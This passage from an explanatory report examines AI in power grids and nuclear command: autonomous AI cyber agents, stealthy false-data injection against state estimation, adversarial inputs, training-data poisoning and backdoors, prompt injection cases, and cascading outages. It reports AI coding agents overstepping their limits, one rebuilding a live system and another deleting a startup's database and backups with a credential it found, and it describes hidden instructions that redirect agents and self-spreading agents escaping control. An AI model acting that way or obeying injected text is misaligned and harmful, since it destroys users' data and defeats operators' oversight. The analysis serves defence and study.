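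AI could help with some of this, because utilities keep engineering drawings and manuals on their office networks, and a model can read thousands of stolen pages faster than any analyst. But the drawings may be out of date, and the only sure way to check them is to operate the equipment, which gives the intruder away. In Kyiv in 2016, the attempt to disable the protective relays failed, apparently because of a programming error. The attackers had no chance to rehearse on the real substation or to try again.

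That case also shows that the final step can be automated without any AI. The software in Kyiv sent its commands by following instructions that people had written after studying the target. An AI agent would have to do that studying itself, and no public incident shows one doing so for a power grid or a military network.

Attackers preparing for a war also need to keep their access hidden until they use it. Volt Typhoon could stay inside American networks for years because it was quiet. The FBI warns that ARTEX produces heavy traffic that may well set off alarms, and that the danger is that attackers will finish before anyone can respond. That would work for theft, but not for holding access in reserve.

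Speed might instead remove the need to break in early and wait. If agents could get from nothing to a working attack within a day, a government could start after the crisis had begun, and its rivals would find no earlier intrusions to warn them. Storm-0940 needed three hours to gain administrator rights in cloud systems. This is sometimes taken as a sign that such speed is possible, but nobody has published a comparable figure for reaching a circuit breaker.

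Vapor Panda succeeded in nine of 200 attempts, or 4.5 per cent. If that were the chance of success at each organisation, an attacker willing to accept any victim would almost certainly find one among 200, but an attacker who needed one specific ministry would fail about nineteen times in twenty. The real odds vary from place to place, and a determined group would try harder at the target it cared about. Even so, present tools are much better suited to causing trouble somewhere than to producing a specific effect at a chosen place and time.

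Some equipment lacks the separation described above. The pump controllers that hackers reached in July 2026 were on the open internet, so the hackers had no office network to cross and little to work out. AI agents that search quickly for neglected systems could plausibly find hundreds of such controllers. The likely result would be many small, local failures at once, at a bad time.

### Would military AI agents be a threat to everyone?

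The most developed argument that AI attackers could cause a catastrophe predates most of this evidence. In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, Dubber and Lazar (2025) consider AI systems that would plan and carry out cyber operations for a state without human direction. They accept that there was no public evidence at the time that anyone had deployed one. Their argument has three premises: such agents are technically feasible, states will build them to attack infrastructure, and an agent that escaped control could copy itself so widely that nobody could remove it.

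To assess feasibility, they went through the seven stages of Lockheed Martin's "kill chain", a standard model of cyberattacks. They found that AI tools could carry out every stage more or less independently except the last, in which the attacker acts on the objective. They called that stage the weakest link because it requires judgement in messy conditions. They thought the main remaining task was to connect the parts under a module that plans the whole operation.

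Events have largely confirmed this for the earlier stages of an attack. ARTEX is a planner of roughly the kind Dubber and Lazar described, and it reached criminals about a year later. Zero Energy shows that strong models can link the steps of a break-in unaided. AI is still weak at the last stage, at least where the objective is physical. In Dubber and Lazar's worked example, an agent learns from stolen documents that officials print a country's electoral rolls a week before a vote, so it wipes the rolls eight days before. Deleting files on a known date is far easier than controlling a power grid, so the example doesn't show that AI could do the latter.

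Their second premise is that states have motives to use such agents. States already threaten one another's infrastructure to coerce, and a small state might want a "cyber dead hand", an agent that would retaliate even if its leaders were dead or cut off. Competition would then push governments to field such agents before testing them properly. Volt Typhoon gives this some support, since it shows that at least one major power wants access to infrastructure, and groups linked to the same state now use AI agents. But the known AI campaigns were for spying or theft, and people still chose the targets. A government that wants to cut the power just as its helicopters arrive has good reason to keep control of the attack. A dead hand would appeal to a government that expected to lose that control anyway, but no such system is publicly known.

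The autonomy of existing cyber weapons is easily overstated. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) defines an autonomous cyber weapon as one that selects its own targets from a set and chooses its own actions without a person approving each engagement. The paper scores eleven past state operations for human control and concludes that none had enough. One of the eleven is Volt Typhoon, whose intruders Microsoft had described as working by hand at the keyboard, so by the paper's own definition it should not count as an autonomous weapon. The paper describes its scores and weights as illustrative.

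The third premise matters most, because if it holds, a bad incident would become a lasting one. One copy of an agent can be switched off, but Dubber and Lazar imagine an agent that spreads copies, or fragments of itself, over many machines in many countries, so that the rest can replace whatever defenders remove. They concede that running a model in pieces over unreliable connections would be slow, and they expect the engineering to lag a few years behind current capability.

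The evidence from 2026 bears on this only indirectly. ARTEX survived its developer's attempt to withdraw it, which supports the warning that code, unlike uranium, can't be recalled once it is out. But people made the copies that survived, rather than ARTEX copying itself. ARTEX also relies on a model running elsewhere, so a provider that notices the abuse can cut it off. The attacker can move to an open model on rented or stolen computers, but a capable model needs more powerful hardware than a pump controller or an office laptop has. An agent that carries its own large model is therefore harder to spread widely than an ordinary worm.

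Dubber and Lazar use worms to answer the objection that such agents would be too fragile. WannaCry and NotPetya, two pieces of self-spreading software from 2017, could not adapt, yet together they caused more than $14 billion in damage. They also argue that computer networks are easier to interpret than a battlefield, because every message follows a published format. That is a good reply for office networks, but in a control room the format of a reading may be clear while its meaning depends on the plant. A reading of zero, for example, may only mean that a sensor has failed. The worms also show that software needs no intelligence to do indiscriminate damage on a huge scale, so a state's AI agent could do great harm without being precise or even working as intended.

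## How can AI systems in these networks be deceived or cut off?

The AI inside a command network is also a target. An attacker can feed it false measurements, craft an input that it will misread, corrupt the data it learns from, hide instructions in text it reads, or cut off the service it runs on. The evidence for these attacks is uneven. Hackers have falsified operators' displays, and drones have hit commercial data centres, but there is no publicly known case of anyone corrupting the data that a model learns from inside a power company or a military headquarters.

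### False measurements

A control centre estimates the condition of the whole grid from readings such as the power flowing along each line. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, analysed this step with a standard simplified model:

z = Hx + e

Here z is the list of readings, x is the list of unknown quantities, mainly the voltage angle at each point of the grid, and e is the list of small errors that all meters make. H is a table of numbers that converts any condition of the grid into the readings it would produce. The grid's layout and the electrical properties of its lines determine these numbers.

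There are more readings than unknowns, so the software finds the estimate x̂ that fits the readings best. It then subtracts the readings this estimate predicts from the ones it received. The differences, z − Hx̂, are called residuals, and if their combined size passes a threshold, the software reports bad data. This works well against a broken meter, because its readings are inconsistent with those of the meters around it.

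It doesn't work against someone who changes several meters in step. Suppose an attacker wants to shift the estimate by an amount c, and adds Hc to the readings. The meters now show what they would have shown if the grid's condition really were x + c. The best estimate moves to x̂ + c, and the residuals are

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

which is what they were before. If the true readings passed the check, so do the false ones.

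In a toy example, three equally accurate meters measure one unknown quantity, with H = (1, 1, 2), so the third meter shows twice the quantity. Readings of 10, 10 and 20 give an estimate of 10. If an attacker changes them to 13, 13 and 26, the estimate becomes 13 and the residual is still zero.

Now suppose the first meter is protected and still reads 10. The best estimate is 12.5, which predicts readings of 12.5, 12.5 and 25. The residuals of −2.5, 0.5 and 1 expose the change, as long as errors that large are normally rare.

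However, the operator can't tell from the residuals which readings are false. The largest residual belongs to the protected meter, the only one of the three with a correct reading. A common way to clean up bad data is to drop the reading with the largest residual and estimate again. Here that would leave 13 and 26, which both fit the same wrong estimate exactly. The operator has to know in advance which meter to trust.

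In a real grid, defenders must protect at least as many meters as there are unknowns. Otherwise, an attacker with access to all the other meters can distort the estimates of those unknowns without changing any protected reading. Liu and colleagues simulated a test grid with 300 nodes and 1,122 meters. In most cases, an attacker needed to alter only 10 meters to introduce a chosen error into the estimate of one unknown, whereas full protection would require securing roughly 300.

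The attacker also needs to be able to change readings at the meters or on their way to the control centre, and to know H, which changes whenever a line goes out for maintenance and which utilities guard closely. Both are difficult. In *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection*, Xiao and Weng (2026) show that not knowing H is less of an obstacle, because an attacker can learn from past readings which new ones look physically possible. They also show that the check has the same blind spot in the more realistic, nonlinear model of the grid. An ordinary neural network that reproduces old readings perfectly may still generate impossible new ones, so they had to build the form of the power equations into theirs. They tested this on simulated grids of up to 200 nodes.

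The same argument applies to many of the AI tools that utilities might use to catch such an attack. A detector that learns what normal readings look like and flags departures from them will accept false readings that look normal, because it has no independent evidence to check them against.

*Cycle-Space Informed Detection of Autoencoded Blind False Data Injection Attacks* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a better defence that uses the map of the grid, which the attacker may not have. Wherever lines form a closed loop, the flows around it must satisfy a physical constraint, and the control centre can check each loop separately. The method worked in simulation on four test grids. The paper also reports a machine-learned attack that evaded both the residual check and detectors that look for odd changes over time. This result deserves caution because the paper's formula moves the readings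 at right angles to anything of the form Hc, and by the algebra above such a change should enlarge the residuals and leave the estimate unchanged.

*Vulnerability Analysis and Consequences of False Data Injection Attack* (Liang, Sankar and Kosut, 2015) simulated hidden attacks in which a control centre adjusted its power stations to suit false data and overloaded transmission lines. But an attacker who must keep every reading plausible has fewer options, and *Analyzing the Impact of AC False Data Injection Attacks* (Iranpour and Narimani, 2025) found that attacks designed to evade the check can do less damage than arbitrary ones.

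Nobody has publicly documented this attack on a working grid, but cruder falsification has happened. Stuxnet, the software that damaged Iranian centrifuges around 2010, replayed recordings of normal readings to operators while the damage was happening. The FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026) reports that hackers altered the data on operators' displays at American facilities that year. They also disabled shutdown and alarm logic, so equipment could become unsafe without anyone being warned. None of these attacks was aimed at AI, but software that took its data from the same source would have reported normal operation.

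An attacker may corrupt the computers used to check a result as well as the one that produced it. SentinelLABS's *fast16* describes sabotage software from 2005 that introduced small errors into engineering calculations. It spread to other computers at the same site, so that someone who repeated a calculation on another machine would get the same wrong answer. The researchers point out that a check on a separate system would have exposed the sabotage.

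### Inputs crafted to be misread

A classifier labels an input, for example as an aircraft or a lorry, or as a short circuit or routine switching. A very simple one multiplies each number in the input by a weight, adds the results and compares the total with a cut-off. Suppose the input has 1,000 numbers, each with a weight of +1 or −1. An attacker who raises every number with a positive weight by 0.01, and lowers every number with a negative weight by the same amount, raises the total by 10. Each change is too small to notice, but together they may alter the label. Neural networks are far more complicated, but small changes can add up in them in much the same way.

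Altering physical objects can also deceive an image classifier. In 2018 Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put a few black and white stickers on a stop sign, which a person would still have recognised. The classifier classified it as a speed-limit sign in about 85 per cent of the video frames they took from a moving car.

The nearest thing to a wartime case of deceiving an AI system is the car tyres that Russian crews began laying across the wings of parked bombers in 2023. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said the following year that tyres on the wings make it hard for many image-recognition models to identify an aircraft. It isn't publicly known whether the tyres have ever saved an aircraft from a missile.

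Crafted inputs matter less inside an industrial control system than where the attacker controls the scene in front of the sensor, as with cameras, radar and satellite images. To feed a crafted input to software that reads meter data, an intruder must already be able to change the data, and could send false measurements instead.

Developers can train a classifier on altered examples, but this helps mainly against the kinds of alteration they included. Adding a second sensor that works by different physics is a stronger defence, because stickers that fool a camera don't affect what a radar detects.

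### Poisoned training data

An attacker who can alter a model's training data doesn't have to tamper with its inputs later. He might teach the model to treat a certain kind of fault as normal, or plant a backdoor, a hidden rule that takes effect only when a chosen trigger appears. A backdoor is hard to find by testing because the model performs normally unless a test contains the trigger.

An attacker may need very little material to corrupt a model through its training data. Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found in 2025 that about 250 documents planted in that data could make a language model produce gibberish whenever a particular phrase appeared. The number hardly changed with model size, even though the larger models learned from far more clean text. But gibberish is an easy goal, so the result doesn't show that 250 documents could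 teach a model to overlook a missile.

The best-known cases outside the laboratory concern spam. Google reported at least four large attempts between late 2017 and early 2018 to retrain Gmail's filter by marking large numbers of junk messages as legitimate. No comparable case has come to light in a control room. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) summarises a workshop whose participants nonetheless thought the risk of poisoning by an adversary was high, partly because it is still hard to tell how AI systems reach their results.

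Poisoning is plausible in these networks for two reasons. First, intruders such as Volt Typhoon have stayed in infrastructure networks for years, long enough to gradually shift a model's baseline for normal activity. Second, the most important events are rare. If a model is trained on data from ten million ordinary hours and twenty emergencies, an attacker who corrupts the data from five emergencies has corrupted a quarter of its emergency examples.

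The usual defences are to record where training data came from, restrict who can change it, and keep an older copy of the model for comparison. The last of these conflicts with the good practice of regularly updating models with new operating data, which American and allied agencies recommend in their guidance on AI in industrial control (discussed at the end of this section). Updates keep a model from becoming outdated, but each one gives an attacker another chance to poison it. A comparison helps only if the older copy predates the intrusion.

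### Instructions hidden in text

A language model receives its instructions and the documents it reads as one stream of text, and it cannot reliably tell them apart. If a document contains a sentence worded as a command, the model may follow it, which is called prompt injection.

Suppose an AI assistant summarises outage reports for a grid operator. An attacker who can file a report adds an instruction to leave one substation out of the summary. The operator sees a fluent, accurate account of everything else. If the assistant could also send messages or change settings, the attacker might include hidden instructions to do that too.

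Two incidents in 2025 showed that outsiders can get hostile instructions to AI agents in everyday use, though neither involved a control network. The security firm Aim Labs demonstrated that a single email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak private data, without the recipient clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said that no customers had been affected. In July, someone slipped a prompt into an official release of Amazon's coding assistant, instructing it to delete users' files and cloud resources. Amazon said that the prompt had done no damage to customers.

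Filters miss some hidden instructions, so limiting what an agent can do is a more dependable defence. An agent that reads messages from outside should not be able to operate equipment, and a person who approves its proposals should see the original document as well as the summary. Checking the original is the first precaution people drop in a crisis, because they use the summary to avoid reading two hundred reports.

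### Losing the service

Many AI tools run on another organisation's computers. If the network link, the data centre or the supplier fails, the tool stops, however well the utility or headquarters has protected its own network.

Accidents show how many services can fail at once. On 20 October 2025, a fault in Amazon's automation disrupted its Virginia data centres and many online services for most of a day. A month earlier, a battery fire at a government data centre in Daejeon, South Korea, shut down more than 600 government computer systems, some of them for weeks. A successful attack on the same buildings could have had the same effect.

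Data centres have also come under deliberate attack. In March 2026, during the Iran war, Amazon said that drones had directly struck two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates and that a nearby strike had damaged a third in Bahrain. Cloud companies divide a region into several sites so that one can take over from another. This protects customers much better against a fire or a failed cooling system than against an enemy that knows where the sites are and can strike several of them.

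A military can also lose an AI supplier while all its machines are still working. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that talks on the use of Anthropic's Claude models then broke down. The company wanted assurances that the military would not use them for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes. In early 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which restricts the military's use of Claude and contractors' use of it in Pentagon work.

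The Pentagon had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August, a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful. On 25 September, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), an appeals court in Washington upheld the other. The vote was two to one, and according to Press Rundown, the majority held that the Pentagon had sufficient grounds to conclude that continuing to integrate Claude into its systems posed a national-security risk covered by the law.

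Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, and that he skipped the notice and the chance to respond that Congress required.

Whoever is right in law, the case shows that a military that builds a private company's model into its planning depends on the company continuing to consent and not changing the model in ways the military dislikes. A contractor that does the same depends on the government not excluding the supplier. Replacing the model takes time in either case. When President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude in February 2026, he gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Staff had to find another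 model, connect it to the same data, test it and learn how it behaves, which nobody can do properly between a missile warning and an impact.

Buyers can reduce the risk of being cut off by running a model on their own computers, qualifying a second supplier, or keeping the older method in working order. A local copy still works if a cable is cut and may still be usable after a dispute with the supplier, depending on the licence, but it needs its own hardware, electricity and maintenance. The older method works only if people still practise it.

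Loss of service is usually the easiest of the five weaknesses to notice, because the tool returns an error or nothing at all. The exception is when a display keeps showing the last forecast without saying when the software made it. The old information then appears current and misleads the operator as a false measurement would.

### Software that sorts warnings or advises commanders

In missile warning, the same five failures would look quite different to the officer on duty, and so would the remedies.

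| What has gone wrong | What the officer might see | What could still expose it |
|---|---|---|
| False sensor data | A clear and consistent missile track | A different kind of sensor on a separate link |
| Crafted input | A real launch labelled harmless, or a harmless event labelled a launch | The raw signal, if an analyst has time to read it |
| Poisoned model | Normal performance until the trigger appears | Fixed rules, or an older model, running alongside |
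| Hidden instruction | A fluent summary with a report missing or slanted | The original reports |
| Lost service | An error message or an out-of-date picture | Voice calls and the procedures that predate the software |

The systems that Mishra and Reiner describe, which apply programmed rules and pass the result to people, still have most of these checks. An attacker can trigger a fixed rule with false data, as the training tape did by accident in 1979, but specialists can read the rule and see why it fired. Mishra and Reiner also write that planners of nuclear systems have historically preferred software with transparent, predictable reasoning. Using a large neural network would mean losing some of that transparency and predictability.

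Using AI in early warning seems riskier than participants in a Federation of American Scientists workshop judged. They counted it among the lower-stakes uses because the software there mainly merges streams of data. But American procedure depends on satellites and radars confirming a launch independently. If one program merges both into a single picture, the officer may no longer notice when they disagree, and a corrupted program can misreport both. Merging is safer when the screen also shows each sensor's own report.

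A program's advice to commanders is harder to check than a missile warning. A second radar can check a missile track, but no instrument can confirm a prediction that an adversary will back down after a limited strike. The workshop's participants put planning, targeting and decision support among the riskier uses of AI, and generally judged the risk highest where programs have little real data to learn from and people have little chance to supervise them. About the only independent check on such advice is for advisers to write down their own judgement before they see the program's.

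*Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* (Shaw, Williams and colleagues, 2025) reports a concern among experts that keeping a human in the loop may be necessary but not sufficient, because new technology can make the information people rely on less reliable. For example, a president could have full control over a decision and still make the wrong one because it was based on a false track.

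People also tend to trust machines more than they should. Workshop participants heard about a considerable body of research in which people follow a machine's directions even when they can see reasons not to. They worried less about outputs that people can validate without time pressure. Maintenance schedules fit that description, but a missile warning may leave only a few minutes to check it.

### What the official guidance covers

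The main official document on AI in industrial control is CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which nine agencies from seven countries issued on 3 December 2025. "Operational technology" means industrial control systems and similar equipment. The document is voluntary, and its advice is strongest on limiting what a faulty AI system can do.

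The agencies advise operators to send data out of the control network to the AI, preferably over one-way links, and not to give the AI a permanent path back in. They want a person involved before AI actively controls equipment, and they want plants to have thresholds for returning to conventional automation or manual control. They write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". They tell companies to keep staff in practice and train them to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor or what they see and hear themselves.

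To guard against loss of service, the agencies advise buyers to ask whether a product can run on their premises, or at least without a constant connection to the vendor's cloud, and to keep the power to switch its AI features off. If companies followed this advice, a cloud outage would be a nuisance rather than an emergency. The advice doesn't cover cases where the government itself excludes a supplier, or where several neighbouring utilities depend on the same model.

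Deception gets much less attention. Prompt injection, adversarial inputs and data poisoning appear only as entries to include in a list of threats, with no test that a product must pass. One-way links that protect the control network from the AI still let false readings reach the AI, because readings travel in the permitted direction. The advice to consult other sensors would help, but an engineer still has to work out which sensors an intruder could not have altered at the same time. For a large grid, that is the difficult calculation Liu and colleagues describe.

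CISA and its partners acknowledge that international technical standards for AI mostly address office computing, and that it is an open question whether current methods of explaining a model's decisions are adequate for industrial plants. Nuclear command has even less guidance. Participants in a Federation of American Scientists workshop in February 2025 knew of no agreed American guidance for judging where AI belongs in NC3, or for comparing AI with simpler ways of giving leaders more time.

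## How do automated systems make a disruption spread?

The effects of a false reading or a lost service can spread because much of the equipment in these networks reacts to trouble without waiting for a person. Programs resend messages that got no answer, traffic moves to whatever still works, suppliers send updates to all their customers at once, and relays disconnect machines that seem to be in danger. These reactions usually help, but Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, show that they can also reinforce one another, as each part of a system steadies itself in a way that destabilizes the next.

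Most of this automation is conventional software following fixed rules. Three of the best-documented recent failures of this kind were an Amazon cloud outage, a faulty security update, and a blackout in Spain and Portugal. Neither AI nor an attacker caused any of them.

### Retries that outlast the fault

A computer that gets no answer to a request normally sends it again. This works well when a message has been lost, but when the server is overloaded, every retry adds to the load.

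Suppose a server receives 80 new requests a second and can handle 100. A fault cuts its capacity to 60, so 20 requests fail in the first second. If the senders repeat every failed request a second later, the server receives 100 requests and 40 fail. The next second it receives 120, and 60 fail. If the senders repeat only half of the failed requests, the number failing each second levels off at 40, because 40 failures lead to 20 retries, which bring the total to 100 requests, 40 more than the server can handle.

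Some software might send two retries for each failure. The last column of the table shows what happens in that case if engineers restore the full capacity of 100 after only two seconds.

| Second | Failures with one retry each, capacity still 60 | Failures with half retried, capacity still 60 | Failures with two retries each, capacity 100 again from the third second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
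| 2 | 40 | 30 | 60 |
| 3 | 60 | 35 | 100 |
| 4 | 80 | 37.5 | 180 |

When the server is repaired, 60 requests are failing. Each is retried twice, so the server receives 200 requests, including 120 retries, and 100 of them fail. The outage therefore continues after its original cause has been fixed. If each failed request had been retried only once, the same repair would have ended the outage, with failures falling from 40 to 20 and then to zero.

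If F requests fail in one second, the number failing in the next is 80 + 2F − 100, or 2F − 20. If F is above 20, the number of failures grows, and if it is below 20, the number falls to zero. This tipping point equals the server's spare capacity, so a crisis makes this kind of failure more likely by raising demand. If worried people and busy officials raised demand from 80 to 95, more than five failures would be enough to start the growth.

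*Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) describes a metastable failure as a temporary failure whose effect persists after the original condition has gone. Farahbakhsh and colleagues reproduced one in a simulation of a server that could handle 35 requests per step and normally received 30. The server recovered from one surge in demand. After a more severe surge, its backlog grew without limit even though demand had returned to normal, because the server was busy processing repeats of requests it had already answered.

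Such failures are rare but make up a large share of the worst outages. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) summarises an earlier study of 22 of them at 11 organisations. Retries kept more than half of the 22 going. At least four of 15 major outages over a decade at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, were also of this type.

The AWS outage of October 2025 followed the same pattern. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces it to the software that keeps the network addresses of a widely used database up to date. One copy of the software, running unusually late, replaced a new list of addresses with an old one. Another copy then deleted the old list as out of date. This left the database with no address from 11.48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October, and the software could not repair the mistake.

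Engineers restored the addresses by 2.25 a.m. By then, the system that manages Amazon's physical servers had lost its regular check-in with a great many of them. It tried to reconnect to them all, but the attempts took so long that they timed out and went back in the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse", and had no established procedure for recovering from it. At 4.14 a.m. engineers began limiting new work and restarting parts of the system, and at 5.28 it was working again, three hours after they had fixed the original fault.

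Other backlogs delayed full recovery until the afternoon. Goodin (2025) reports in *A single point of failure triggered the Amazon outage affecting millions* that one monitoring service received more than 17 million complaints about the services of 3,500 organisations.

### Load that moves to the survivors

When one of several machines or lines fails, the others take over its work. Suppose three power lines each carry 70 units and can safely carry 100. If one fails, the remaining two must carry 105 each. A relay then disconnects one overloaded line, leaving the last with 210. If each line had carried no more than two-thirds of its limit, the grid could have lost any one of them safely, but at least a third of the capacity would have gone unused on ordinary days.

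The blackout of August 2003 affected about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. It spread largely because power lines in Ohio failed after touching trees, and their load moved to other lines until those failed too. Alarm software at the local utility had stopped working, so its operators didn't realise what was happening for most of the hour in which they could have acted.

Cloud services can fail similarly. On the morning of the October 2025 outage, AWS was bringing new servers into use before their network settings had arrived. Its load balancers, which share out requests among servers, automatically remove any machine that doesn't respond to a check. Healthy machines failed the check, returned when they passed it, and failed again. The extra checking slowed the checking system, which then triggered an automatic switch away from whole sites. Customers saw errors wherever the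 remaining equipment could not handle the load.

Those errors began at 5.30 a.m., and AWS's monitoring detected the problem at 6.52. At 9.36 engineers turned off the automatic switching, which brought all the healthy equipment back into service. AWS does not say how many customers were affected. The engineers had to disable a safety feature to end this part of the outage, which people under pressure may be reluctant to do when they suspect an attack.

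### One update, millions of machines

Spare machines don't help if they receive the same faulty software as the machines they back up. On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike, an American security company, sent its customers a file of new rules for detecting intruders. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the rules required 21 inputs, but the program on customers' computers supplied only 20. Earlier rules had accepted any value for the 21st input, so the program had never tried to read it. When the new rules made it do so, the program read past the end of its list and crashed Windows. The software that checked new files before release was designed on the assumption that the program would supply 21 inputs, so it approved the file.

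Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update* reports that the faulty CrowdStrike file was available for 78 minutes, from 04:09 to 05:27 UTC. Microsoft counted about 8.5 million affected devices. That was less than one per cent of all Windows machines, but TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* reports major disruption at hospitals and airlines. Large organisations with a lot to protect are the most likely to buy such software, so a fault in it does harm out of proportion to the number of machines affected.

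Withdrawing the file did not fix the machines that had already crashed. Many crashed again at every restart because the security program loads early when a computer starts. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The biggest-ever global outage* explains that staff had to go to each of these machines in person. The number of machines reporting to CrowdStrike did not return to about 99 per cent of its earlier level until 29 July.

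CrowdStrike's product also runs AI models on each computer, but the company says the rules were separate from those models. A faulty AI model sent out in the same way would reach just as many machines. It might be harder to notice, because a model that misjudges its inputs doesn't necessarily crash anything.

### Protection that disconnects working equipment

Power plants have relays that disconnect them from the grid when the voltage goes beyond safe limits. Each relay protects its own plant, but if the voltage is outside those limits across a whole region, many relays act at once and the grid loses the plants it needs.

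Automated systems made a disruption spread in Spain on 28 April 2025. Operators had just calmed two episodes in which power swung back and forth across the European grid, and Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* explains that their measures also raised the voltage. Many plants were helping to hold the voltage down by absorbing reactive power, which oscillates between equipment and the grid without doing useful work. When a plant disconnected, the grid lost that help, the voltage rose further, and more plants disconnected.

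*Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), published by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, gives a timeline of the collapse. A transformer near Granada disconnected at 12:32:57, cutting off 355 megawatts of generation. Another 727 megawatts disconnected at 12:33:16, and 928 more a second later. At 12:33:19 Spain and Portugal lost synchronization with the rest of the European grid, and within five seconds both countries' grids had collapsed.

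More than 50 million people lost power, for up to 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in parts of Spain. Before the collapse, the grid had lost just over 2.5 gigawatts of generation, including smaller losses. Digital Substation reports that 25.6 gigawatts of Spanish demand then went unserved, about ten times as much. According to The Sun Malaysia, the chair of ENTSO-E's board said nothing in the findings indicated a cyberattack.

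Some of the plants should have stayed connected. The panel found relays set to disconnect plants at voltages below the level the rules required them to withstand, and others that acted instantly instead of waiting for a brief spike to pass. The emergency system that cuts off customers to save the grid worked as designed, but it was designed for a shortage of power. Cutting off customers reduces the load on the lines, which tends to raise the voltage.

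Manual control can also be too slow. Spain had shunt reactors, which could have lowered the voltage, but operators had to connect them by hand. Only about 58 per cent of the reactors' capacity was in use at 12:32, and the operators had no time to connect the rest. The panel recommends automating the reactors.

### AI agents with power over live systems

Engineers can in principle examine a fixed rule before they rely on it, but an AI agent chooses its own actions, so its permissions matter more. Agents have already caused several outages and data losses in ordinary companies, although there is no public record of one doing so in a grid control room or a military headquarters.

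In December 2025, AWS engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, make changes to a live system. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, which summarises a *Financial Times* investigation, says the tool chose to delete and rebuild the whole environment, causing a 13-hour interruption. Kiro had the same permissions as the engineer using it, and nobody else had to approve the change.

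Amazon rejects this account and blames user error, saying that a misconfigured role could have caused the same problem with any tool. It says the incident affected only a service for tracking cloud spending, in one region, and that no customers contacted it about the incident. Both sides describe permissions that were too broad. Amazon now requires a second person's review for access to live systems.

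Mallett (2026) reports in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* that in April 2026 an agent in the coding tool Cursor deleted the live database of a startup called PocketOS in nine seconds. Smith (2026) writes in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* that the agent had found a credential in the company's code during a routine task, and that it also deleted backups. The credential was a powerful one, and the company had kept its recent backups within the agent's reach. The founder said the company restored its data from a copy about three months old. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, describes a July case in which an agent with unrestricted rights mistook a live database for a test one. The backups saved only part of the data.

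Requiring a person to carry out the change doesn't remove the risk. Amazon's shopping site had several serious outages in one week of March 2026, one of which stopped customers from checking out for six hours, according to Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*. In a blog post quoted by Fortune (2026), Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools. In that one, an engineer followed wrong advice that an agent had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. The engineer could have stopped the mistake but evidently had no reason to doubt the advice.

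It is hard to say how common such failures are. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which AI agents did damage without an attacker, but Cyera sells protection against such damage, and the count doesn't give a failure rate without the number of agents that ran safely.

Some engineers want agents to respond first to every fault and call a person only when they are stuck. Hochstein (2026) points out in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* that this would mean using some of the most complex software ever built to control a system automatically. If many sites in a control network used the same model, agents at all of them could also misread the same unusual event and make the same wrong repair within minutes. This would be a common-cause failure, much like the one the CrowdStrike update caused.

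### What an attacker could gain

An attacker who can set off one of these reactions doesn't have to control the whole network. In the retry example, two seconds of reduced capacity are enough to start an outage that then continues by itself. Farahbakhsh and colleagues therefore assume that an adversary chooses the initial shock, and try to prove that a system will recover from any shock the adversary imposes.

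Attackers have already benefited from retries. In October 2016, hijacked cameras and other devices flooded Dyn, an American company that helped direct internet users to websites. Dyn reported that legitimate computers repeating failed lookups raised traffic to 10 to 20 times its normal volume. The company could not simply block these retries because it had trouble telling them from the attack.

Software updates can spread an attack widely. In 2017, the attackers behind NotPetya first spread it through the update system of a Ukrainian accounting program, so they only had to break into one supplier to enter many companies. In a power grid, an intruder who switched off a few plants or falsified the readings that protective equipment relies on might cause the rest of the equipment to disconnect automatically. An intruder could also try to make operators' accounts look suspicious so that security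 software automatically cuts them off.

Spain's grid was unusually weak that day, and on most days it would probably have survived the loss of 2.5 gigawatts. An attacker would need to know when the grid was close to collapse, which even its operators failed to see. The attacker also couldn't be sure how far the failure would spread. NotPetya, which Western governments attribute to Russian military intelligence, spread to companies around the world, including some in Russia. That uncertainty would make such a weapon hard for a government to use if it wanted a brief, local blackout to support a raid, but might not matter if it only wanted to cause confusion.

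### Ways to dampen the spread

Senders can wait longer after each failed attempt to give an overloaded server time to catch up. In Farahbakhsh and colleagues' simulation, this eliminated the self-sustaining failure. They prefer having the server handle original requests before retries, which avoids the added delay. That matters in a command network, where an urgent order should not wait behind thousands of repeated requests for a weather report. AWS is changing some of its systems to accept less new work as the queue grows.

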